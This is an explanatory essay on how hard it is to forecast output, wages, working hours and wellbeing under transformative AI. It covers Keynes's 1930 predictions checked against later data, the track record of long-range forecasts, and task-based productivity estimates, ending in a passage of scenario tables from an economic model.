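# Limits on forecasting economic and welfare outcomes under transformative AI

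## What is being forecast and why transformative AI makes it harder

Economists, AI researchers and governments have begun to forecast how much an economy with far more capable AI would produce, who would own it, what people would want from it and how well they would live. Public decisions already depend on such forecasts. Pension promises and tax codes last for decades, so the legislatures that set them are making assumptions about growth and wages, even if unstated. Forecasters usually assume that past relationships, such as the one between investment and output, will continue, and over a year or two they tend to. "Transformative AI" means technology powerful enough that some of these relationships would no longer hold.

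*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) offers a measurable threshold. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI counts as transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average.

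### Output, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, so it picks up better methods, better organisation and new knowledge. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of labour and capital combined. In growth rates the division becomes a subtraction:

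TFP growth = growth of output − growth of combined inputs

In 2025 the output of private US businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent and their combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, which left total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. TFP growth averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25 and 0.6 percent in 2007–19. Three to five times those averages would be 1.8 to 5 percent a year, depending on which period is the baseline. If inputs kept growing at their recent rate of 1.6 percent, output would then grow by roughly 3.5 to 6.5 percent a year, not counting the extra investment that a boom would bring.

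That is fast for a rich country, but it need not amount to an industrial revolution. If TFP grew by 4 percent a year for five years and then stopped growing, the economy would be about a fifth more productive. Growth would pass the numerical threshold during those years, but the overall change would fall far short of Karnofsky's definition. British income per head grew by well under 1 percent a year around 1800, but that growth transformed the country because it continued for generations.

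The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits; the rest goes to owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 52.9 percent for US nonfarm business in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the bureau's later figure, 52.8 percent, and compares it with 63.9 percent in early 2000. Much of that fall came before generative AI. Measuring the share also requires an assumption, because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is a wage and how much is profit. The bureau assigns the self-employed the same hourly pay as employees in their sector.

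*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) describes a chapter in which Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If people stop paying for legal advice because a free AI system gives better advice, measured output can fall even though they are better off. A forecaster could therefore predict GDP correctly and still misjudge the change in living standards.

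### Wants and wellbeing

Forecasts of economic arrangements cover output, wages, ownership, and institutions such as firms, markets and tax systems. Forecasting preferences is a separate task that involves predicting whether people will want to work, what they will buy when they are much richer, and whether they will pay more for a human teacher than for a machine. Most economic models take preferences as given. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's agenda lists nine challenges, including growth, income distribution and human well-being, but has no separate heading for preferences.

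Anyone forecasting wellbeing must first define it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted philosophical theories of wellbeing into three families, and survey researchers use another measure.

- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it holds more pleasure than pain.
- Preference satisfaction: it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.
- Life satisfaction: it goes well to the extent that the person, looking at it as a whole, judges that it does.
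- Objective list: it goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, whether or not the person asks for them.

Pleasure, preference satisfaction, life satisfaction and objective goods tend to move together in ordinary times, so a forecaster can be vague about which one counts as welfare. They could diverge under transformative AI. For example, if a hospital replaces a nurse with machines and the government replaces her wage in full, her days may become more pleasant, but she may still want to nurse and may rate her life a little lower than before. She has also lost an achievement that belongs on most objective lists. Whether she is better off depends on which account of welfare the forecaster uses. A forecaster who uses preferences also has to specify when those preferences are held. If she stops wanting to nurse after three years,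 two forecasters can agree on every fact and still disagree about her welfare, because one judges her later life by her old preferences and the other by her new ones.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and other forecasters, separate two kinds of prediction that public debate often runs together. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the chance that AI progress is slow. A conditional forecast gives the outcome if some stated thing happens, such as AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Simple arithmetic connects them. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a one-in-five chance and expects growth of 6 percent a year with it and 2 percent without it. Her average forecast is

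0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 percent

which looks unremarkable and conceals a belief that growth might triple. Her median forecast would conceal more. It would sit close to 2 percent, because the fast world is too unlikely to move the midpoint much.

A scenario describes a possible future in detail, without necessarily saying how likely it is. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" case with GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked the economists contributing to the volume they edited to assume that a very powerful AI already exists and to think through what follows for their own field. Planners can use a scenario without agreeing on its probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly with language models, compares this to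 defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency because it is plausible and would matter a great deal.

Forecasters who give probabilities are usually tested on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. A weather service can check this within months because it issues a forecast every day and soon sees whether it rained. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of human-level AI have no such record, because the event has not happened, and that a person who is calibrated on precise questions about next year may be badly calibrated on vague ones about 2050. Conditional forecasts can never be scored if the condition is not met, and scenarios without probabilities cannot be tested for calibration.

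### Four sources of error

The most familiar forecasting errors come from uncertain inputs. Forecasts of AI's economic effects multiply several estimates: how many tasks AI can do, how many of those are worth automating, how much automating each one saves, and how fast firms adopt AI. If all four are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of sixteen. Forecasters can at least be honest about this kind of error by widening their ranges, and better data will narrow them.

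A wider range helps less when the structure of the economy changes, because the forecast then assumes the wrong relationship between the inputs and the result. Suppose a shop that charges for returns finds that 5 percent of its customers send goods back. It makes returns free and budgets for 5 percent, but 20 percent send goods back because people now order three sizes and keep one. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that behaviour measured under old rules shifts when the rules change, because people chose that behaviour in response to the rules. He was criticising the large statistical models that governments used to predict the effects of policy. Such a model might show that higher inflation had gone with lower unemployment, but once a government tried to exploit the pattern, workers and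 firms would expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the pattern would disappear.

Lucas's remedy was to model the tastes and technology that underlie people's behaviour, then work out how people would act under the new rules. This works only if tastes and technology stay fixed, or at least change in ways the economist can specify. Transformative AI changes technology by definition and may well change tastes.

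Researchers have already described some possible structural changes. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that standard forecasts treat AI as a one-time change in how firms produce, and so leave out any slow effect on the stock of knowledge that people share. Private productivity could rise for years while that stock shrank. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, in another chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, model a related mechanism, in which AI passes information on so well that producing original information is no longer profitable. Both effects are theoretical and their sizes have not been measured. *Cognitive Commons* holds that nobody can assign probabilities to its scenarios until the relevant elasticities (how strongly one quantity responds to another) have been estimated. Institutions could change too. Economists since Friedrich Hayek have argued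 that markets beat central planning because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, also in the volume, argue that AI able to collect and process that knowledge could reverse the advantage. Forecasters who assume that today's mix of firms and markets will persist are assuming, probably without noticing, that this reversal won't happen.

Changes in what people want are harder to foresee because forecasters tend to judge the future by their own present wants. A man of thirty might save enough for a sailing boat in retirement, then find at sixty-five that he would rather garden. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the economy and technology people live with. Stevenson, in the same volume, offers a precedent in the mechanisation of housework, after which women who had spent their days running a household found purpose elsewhere.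 This suggests that people adapt, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will adapt to. AI could also affect wants more directly than household machines did, since people already ask it what to buy, read and do.

The remaining source of error is an actor more capable than the forecaster. A person who hires a good tax adviser can predict that his tax bill will fall, but not which provisions the adviser will use, because the adviser knows the tax code better than he does. Past economic forecasters had to predict the behavior of clever people, but those people had the same general kind of intelligence as the forecasters. If AI systems run firms, design products and look for gaps in regulations, forecasters may have to predict the results of strategies that no human has thought of.

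### What Popper's argument rules out

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that this last difficulty is a matter of logic. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because predicting a discovery in full means making it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history so far as it depends on new knowledge. He also argued that no predictor, whether a person or a machine, can work out its own future results before reaching them.

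If AI speeds up discovery, Popper's argument applies to more of the future. But Popper himself said the argument has limits. It rules out foreseeing the content of discoveries, but it allows conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, for example, Ben Jones argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back the pace of innovation. One can accept or dispute this claim without knowing what the machines would invent.

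Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers extrapolated it for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it true. But the forecast held partly because the industry organised itself to meet it, so the example slightly overstates how well extrapolation works. Sarma and colleagues recount that chip makers used the trend as the baseline for their shared technology roadmaps, and that Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI forecasts might also help bring about what they predict by attracting money and talent, or help prevent it by alarming regulators.

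The protection also weakens as the question becomes more detailed. Total output averages over many discoveries, so a forecaster may be able to say something about it without knowing what any of them will be. Whether pharmacists' wages rise or fall depends much more on the specific inventions.

### The spread of growth forecasts

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of 2 percent, the low figure would double the economy in about 33 years and the high figure in two and a half. After ten years, the economy would be 1.23 times its present size under the low forecast, compared with 1.22 times with no contribution from AI, and 16 times under the high forecast.

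These estimates differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Some predict US GDP, one group models world output, and others predict only productivity. Some estimates are also predictions, while others show what would happen in a given scenario. Those near the bottom of the range, such as the 0.07 points of yearly TFP growth that Karger and colleagues cite from the economist Daron Acemoglu, are predictions about AI adoption that the forecasters consider realistic in the near term. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh give a much higher figure of 18 percent growth a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a scenario in which machines take over all work within twenty years. An economist who thinks full automation very unlikely can accept the arithmetic behind the 18 percent and still forecast 2 percent growth.

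## Keynes's 1930 forecast of income, working hours and wants

None of the growth forecasts for AI has come due yet, but an older forecast of a similar kind nearly has. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes tried to work out what economic life would be like in a hundred years. The Depression had begun, and many people around him thought the great age of progress was over. Keynes disagreed, and made three claims about the world of 2030:

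- The standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930.
- So little work would need doing that people could share it out in a fifteen-hour week.
- With their material needs met, people would stop admiring the pursuit of money, and their main problem would be how to live well with so much free time.

Keynes's income forecast has come true. His forecast of working hours will be wrong by a wide margin, and his claim about what people would care about is too vague to score.

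### The income claim

Income that grows at a rate g for a century multiplies by (1 + g)^100, so Keynes's range corresponds to a narrow band of growth rates:

1.014^100 ≈ 4 and 1.021^100 ≈ 8

Keynes supported his forecast with two rough estimates. If capital grew by 2 percent a year, it would increase about sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent a year. He also estimated that living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold since about 1700, so he was forecasting at least as large a rise in a single century.

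Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's essay with British records. Real GDP per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, or growth of about 2 percent a year. Even if British growth had stopped in 2011, Keynes's income forecast for 2030 would still be right. In the US national accounts, real GDP per person in the mid-2020s is roughly seven times its 1929 level, also growth of about 2 percent a year.

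A small error in the growth rate would have made the forecast badly wrong. At 1 percent a year, incomes would have grown 2.7-fold over a century, and at 3 percent, 19-fold. In predicting that humanity would solve its economic problem, Keynes also assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. British and American incomes still reached his range, although the Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since he wrote.

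### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes based the fifteen-hour week on judgement rather than calculation. He thought people would still need some work to feel content, and that three hours a day ought to be enough. Crafts converts this to 780 hours a year and compares it with the recorded hours of British men, since Keynes was clearly writing about men's jobs. The forecast in the bottom row is Crafts's reconstruction.

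| British men | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work, hours a year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |
| Waking hours a week outside paid work | 63.9 | 76.6 | 97 |
| Expected years of retirement, at age 20 | 4.7 | 16.4 | none |
| Share of waking life after 20 in paid work | 38.5% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

Paid hours fell by about eight a year over this period. At that pace British men would reach the fifteen-hour week around 2140.

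Keynes's forecast fits American records less well. Crafts cites estimates by the economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis for people aged 25 to 54. In 1930 the average man did 44.7 hours of paid work a week and the average woman 10.1. By 1970 he did 40.1 and she did 15.7. Their combined hours rose by one because women's hours increased by more than men's fell. In Britain, the share of married women in employment rose from 10 percent in 1931 to 49 percent in 1971. Keynes mentioned wives only to say that well-off wives who had no housework left to do were already having nervous breakdowns.

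Our World in Data (2024) puts recent working hours at 1,300 to 1,800 a year per worker, about half the level of the late nineteenth century, with the United States near the top of that range. Our World in Data warns in *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) that some of the recorded fall may come from a change of definition, because the long series covers full-time production workers outside farming until 1938 and everyone with a job from 1950.

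Keynes's income and hours forecasts are also less independent than they look. Income reached his range partly because people worked longer hours than he forecast. Suppose British men had cut their hours to 780 a year by 2011, everyone else had cut theirs in proportion, and output per hour had still reached its actual 2011 level. GDP per person would have been about 2.2 times its 1931 level, which is roughly what Britain had in the mid-1960s and well below Keynes's range. Even a fourfold rise in income with a fifteen-hour week would have required output per hour to rise about thirteenfold. This estimate is crude, since people might well produce more per hour in a shorter week, but the gap is large.

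Keynes's claim about wants is hard to check because no statistic measures whether people have stopped admiring wealth, and he thought avarice would stay useful for "at least another hundred years". But real consumption per person in Britain rose 4.7-fold between 1931 and 2011, almost as fast as income, so people had not lost interest in buying things.

### Why people kept working

Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also means they lose more wages for each hour off. Keynes assumed that people would mostly choose more time off. Economists have since debated why they didn't, and Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008) collects some of their explanations.

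Perhaps people kept finding new things to want, such as kidney transplants and cheap flights to Spain, which were not available in 1930. The rise in consumption fits this explanation, but it would fit almost any other. New goods also made free time more attractive. Television, for example, gave people something to earn money for but also a reason to stay at home. Crafts cites the economic historian Dora Costa, who thinks retirement became more enjoyable partly because recreation became cheaper and more varied.

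In his 1930 essay, Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying them lifts them above others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he based his forecast on the absolute ones. Economists now use the term "positional goods" for things people value for rank, such as a house near the best school. If every family in town works five extra hours a week to bid for one of these houses, prices rise and the same number of families get one, but a family that cuts its hours while the others don't falls behind.

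Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in a 1998 survey of staff and students at Harvard's school of public health. About half would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer would accept shorter holidays in order to have longer ones than other people. If people compete over income but not over time off, they will work more than they would if they could all agree to stop competing. Hypothetical answers from one university are weak evidence, but Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park (2005) found a consistent pattern across ten rich countries, where people worked longer hours when inequality was greater.

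Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that ordinary workers were unable to cut back their hours because the well-off took most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, "when working hours stopped falling". Crafts's figures don't fit this well. British men's hours fell by 8.8 a year between 1931 and 1981 and by 7.4 a year between 1981 and 2011, so the fall slowed a little but did not stop. The men with the best prospects did not cut back their paid work. Time diaries show that highly educated men averaged 320 minutes of paid work a day in 1974 and 332 in 2014, counting weekends. Less educated men went from 356 minutes to 318, though some of that fall may be joblessness. Low pay may have kept some people at work, but it can't explain why highly educated men work more than they used to.

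Graduates may work as much as they do because they enjoy their jobs. A surgeon probably gets more satisfaction from an extra hour at work than a factory hand did in 1930. The diaries cannot separate this motive from higher hourly pay or competition for rank, and earlier retirement is evidence against enjoyment as a general explanation. Crafts estimates that even if death rates had stayed at their 1931 level, the expected length of retirement would have risen from 4.7 to 7.6 years, because men now leave work earlier. British people over 65 also report higher life satisfaction than people of working age, contrary to Keynes's fear of a general breakdown.

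Institutions also affect working hours, because one worker can seldom choose his own. Over half of the extra free time that British men gained before retirement came as holidays, which rose from 2.2 to 5.8 weeks a year. Pensions based on final salary, however, discouraged shorter hours. Crafts gives the example of a man who goes half-time at 55 and whose pension is two-thirds of his final salary. He loses five years' pay in wages by 65, and then a third of a year's pay in every year of retirement. Because longer lives mean more years on the reduced pension, the total cost rises from 8.8 years' pay at the life expectancy of 1931 to 11 at that of 2011.

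Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, who compiled the older data that Our World in Data uses, found that from about 1900 Americans were already working longer hours than Europeans at a given income. This makes it harder to credit unions and labour laws for Europe's shorter hours. Huberman and Minns partly attribute the difference to geography, since people in sparsely populated countries had shorter commutes.

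Some evidence supports rank, pensions and the rising cost of time off as explanations for Keynes's error, but nobody has established how much of the error each one explains. A forecaster in 1930 would have needed to foresee all three and their relative strength.

### Leisure over a lifetime

Crafts partly defends Keynes by pointing out that weekly hours leave out retirement. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect about 268,000 waking hours outside paid work over the rest of his life, 58 percent more than in 1931. Keynes made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructs one from a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s predicted, which gives a rise of 53 percent. On this measure, people gained more free time than Keynes would have forecast.

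This defence is weaker than it seems, because about 69 percent of the gain in free time falls in retirement, which grew mainly because people live longer. A man who lives ten years longer has more free time even if he works just as many hours, whereas Keynes expected people to choose to work less. A man in 2011 could still expect to do 79,000 hours of paid work, compared with 35,000 in the reconstructed forecast. Paid work fell about three-fifths of the way to the forecast level when measured as a share of waking life, and a little under two-fifths of the way when measured by weekly hours.

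Housework also takes up some of the gain. When only leisure is counted, Crafts's central estimate is a rise of 42 percent, compared with 56.5 percent in the reconstruction. That estimate depends on his figure for men's housework in 1931, which he calls an educated guess.

### How other long-range forecasts have done

People remember Keynes's essay because he was famous and partly right, so it is a poor sample of long-range forecasting. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a better sample in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that many old forecasts cannot be scored. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370), but a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because the forecasters never defined "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there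 is rarely a simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

Graders can also disagree widely. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy. Luu, a software engineer, graded the list Diamandis cited and found 7 percent accuracy. Other well-known futurists whom Luu could score got between 3 and 10 percent. Karnofsky (2022) judges futurists more favorably in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He had researchers grade the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, mostly made thirty or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent.

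The measured accuracy of technology forecasts depends heavily on what counts as success. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020, and army scientists gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1. A forecast could pass if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, even if no army had adopted it, and the study did not count technologies that the forecasters had missed. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also required the timing to be about right, which for a twenty-year forecast meant within six years either way. Kott and Perconti report that only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead passed that test, compared with 38 or 39 percent of shorter ones.

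Forecasters did better where a steady trend was visible. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications did. Albright attributes this to costs in those fields, which were already falling steadily in 1967.

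The most careful evidence on political forecasting comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, of whether countries would declare nuclear weapons and whether borders would change. The score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as they did on nuclear weapons. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. But forecasters showed some skill at 25 years, at least on slow-moving questions where the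 usual answer is that nothing changes.

*Futurism's Track Record* argues, from impressions rather than a systematic count, that past futurists judged technical feasibility far better than long-term social consequences. Keynes fits that description. He foresaw the rise in income in countries whose growth averaged about 2 percent a year, but misjudged what people would do with the gains.

Extending a trend can also go badly wrong. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought, predicting in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Keynes's forecast worked because growth stayed steady, which it would not do under transformative AI. Forecasters would need a new estimate of growth, and would still have to guess how people will divide the gains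 between goods and free time.

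## Forecasts of output and wages built from tasks

Economists who doubt that past growth rates will carry over to an economy with much better AI have tried to build new ones from the bottom up. They divide the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, estimate how much AI will save on each, and add up the savings. To do the adding they use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a shop spends 5 percent of its budget on bookkeeping and bookkeeping becomes 20 percent cheaper, the shop's total costs fall by 1 percent. Hulten showed that roughly the same sum works for a whole economy:

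productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

This approach is attractive because forecasters don't need to know how the tasks combine. In an efficient economy, spending on a task already reflects how much people value a little more of it.

### Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. He got 0.66 percent in total, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, took the formula from a draft of Acemoglu's paper, chose their own inputs, and got 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. Each estimate is the product of four numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists side by side.

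| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth paying for | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The two exposure estimates differ by a factor of three, which accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap on a log scale. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Another study of tasks put the figure for rich countries at 18.5 percent, so the figure Aghion and Bunel chose is the outlier. They also had to assume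 that 60 percent of tasks account for about 60 percent of GDP.

Both relied on research about computer vision to judge where AI would be worth paying for. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that US firms would save money by adopting AI in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu used that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, in line with recent trends, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Their approach seems better to the extent that falling computing costs are among the safer predictions about the next decade. But all these figures are based on computer vision, while most of the argument is about language models.

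Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging the results of two trials. In one, professionals using ChatGPT gained 40 percent, and in the other, customer service agents gained 14 percent in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the agents' gain after three months, about 25 percent, and added a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that trial out because the programming task was so narrow. All three trials tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so they probably understate what current systems save on the same tasks.

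None of these choices is absurd, but the formula multiplies them, so their differences compound. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu, when they use the lowest figure they found for each input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. The research available in 2024 was therefore compatible with both Acemoglu's estimate and one about eighteen times as large.

Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that needs no data on tasks. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s, when electricity spread through industry, than it had before the First World War. In the United States it grew 0.8 points a year faster in 1996–2007, during the computing boom, than in the decade before. They infer that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, but this mostly restates their assumption that AI is about as important as electricity or computers.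 The timing is even less certain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace one central drive shaft with a motor on each machine. Aghion and Bunel date modern AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect the gains within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

### Large savings, new tasks and research

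Hulten's formula is accurate only for small changes, because it holds each task's share of spending fixed. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share usually changes, in a way that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one task can replace another. A restaurant, for example, still needs cooks even if its bookkeeping is free. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of one task halves relative to the rest, people buy only about 1.4 times as much of it, so they spend less on it than before.

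With an elasticity of σ, the cost of a unit of output is

cost = (sum over tasks of share × price^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where each share is the task's share of spending before anything changed. Take σ = 0.5, hold wages and the price of capital fixed, and make half of all tasks ten times cheaper:

cost = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0.1)² ≈ 0.43

Output per unit of input is one divided by this cost, or about 2.3 times its old level. If the same tasks become free, the cost is 0.5² = 0.25 and output per unit of input rises only fourfold, because the other half of the work still has to be done at its old cost. The table compares these exact figures with Hulten's formula, applied to proportional changes with the share held at one half.

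| Price of half of all tasks | Output per unit of input, exact | Hulten's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent lower | 1.053 times | 1.054 times |
| Halved | 1.37 times | 1.41 times |
| Ten times lower | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Free | 4 times | no limit |

The approximation is excellent for a saving of 10 percent. After a tenfold fall in cost, the cheaper tasks make up only 24 percent of spending, down from 50, so each further saving on them counts for about half as much as the first.

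The fourfold limit depends heavily on the elasticity. If half of all tasks become free, output per unit of input doubles with an elasticity of zero, rises fourfold with 0.5, and rises 32-fold with 0.8. With an elasticity of one or more, there is no limit. Economists do not know the right value. The usual 0.5 comes from Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from well below one to above it. The elasticity hardly matters for the savings that Acemoglu considered, but it is central to the dispute over whether growth could become explosive.

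Hulten's formula also gives no weight to tasks that do not exist yet, because nobody spends anything on them. Thirty years ago no nurse monitored patients remotely, so a forecaster adding up savings on the tasks of that time would have missed that job. The formula leaves out research too. Cheaper production raises the level of output once, after which growth returns to normal, but Aghion and Bunel think AI that helps people find new ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. They left this effect out of their estimate because they saw no good way to measure it. They also left out the possibility that the few large firms controlling data and computing power will keep competitors away, which would lower the estimate.

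### The Anthropic Institute's model

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three other economists. It replaces the approximation with exact solutions and adds a labour market. Anthropic sells the Claude AI models, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI and the economy, and some of the economic model's inputs come from records of how people use Claude. But the equations and inputs are public, and Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

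The model divides work into single pieces, such as one contract review. Either a worker or a machine does each piece, whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between pieces is 0.5. AI affects only the "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers. Three inputs determine the productivity gain: how much of all paid work AI can affect, how much of that people actually use it for, and how much it saves each time. In the middle scenario these are 30 percent, 40 percent and 0.45 (in natural logarithms, equal to a productivity gain of 57 percent). Labour earns 60 percent of income, so Hulten's formula gives

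0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or a rise in TFP of about 3 percent. The exact answer is 2.9 percent. Up to this point the model is close to Acemoglu's, with larger inputs.

Who receives the gain depends on further inputs. AI can help a worker do a task, or it can take the task over. If it takes the task over, all the pay for that task moves to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves very little by switching. New tasks for people may replace some of the lost ones. Firms also need more computers and other equipment, and if these are slow to arrive, their price rises and takes part of the gain away from wages. To a first approximation,

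0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital ≈ rise in TFP

In the middle scenario, wages are only about 2 percent higher than they would be without AI. The gain would be 5.5 percent if the rental price of capital did not change, but firms bid that price up by 4.6 percent.

Workers who lose cognitive jobs then look for other jobs month by month. In normal times, searching outside their own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as searching inside it, and the most extreme scenario lowers this to 4 percent. Cognitive wages also fall slowly, and firms lay people off in the meantime. It takes a year to close half of the gap between these wages and the level that would employ everyone.

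The two groups of occupations are crude. The technical paper counts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, as cognitive workers, but the public summary, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, uses nursing as an example of a less exposed job that a displaced coder might move into.

### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates that, in mid-2026, AI could affect about 14 percent of paid work and people used it for about a tenth of that work. The results are for the start of 2030 and are measured against an economy without AI, in which GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

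| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
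| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

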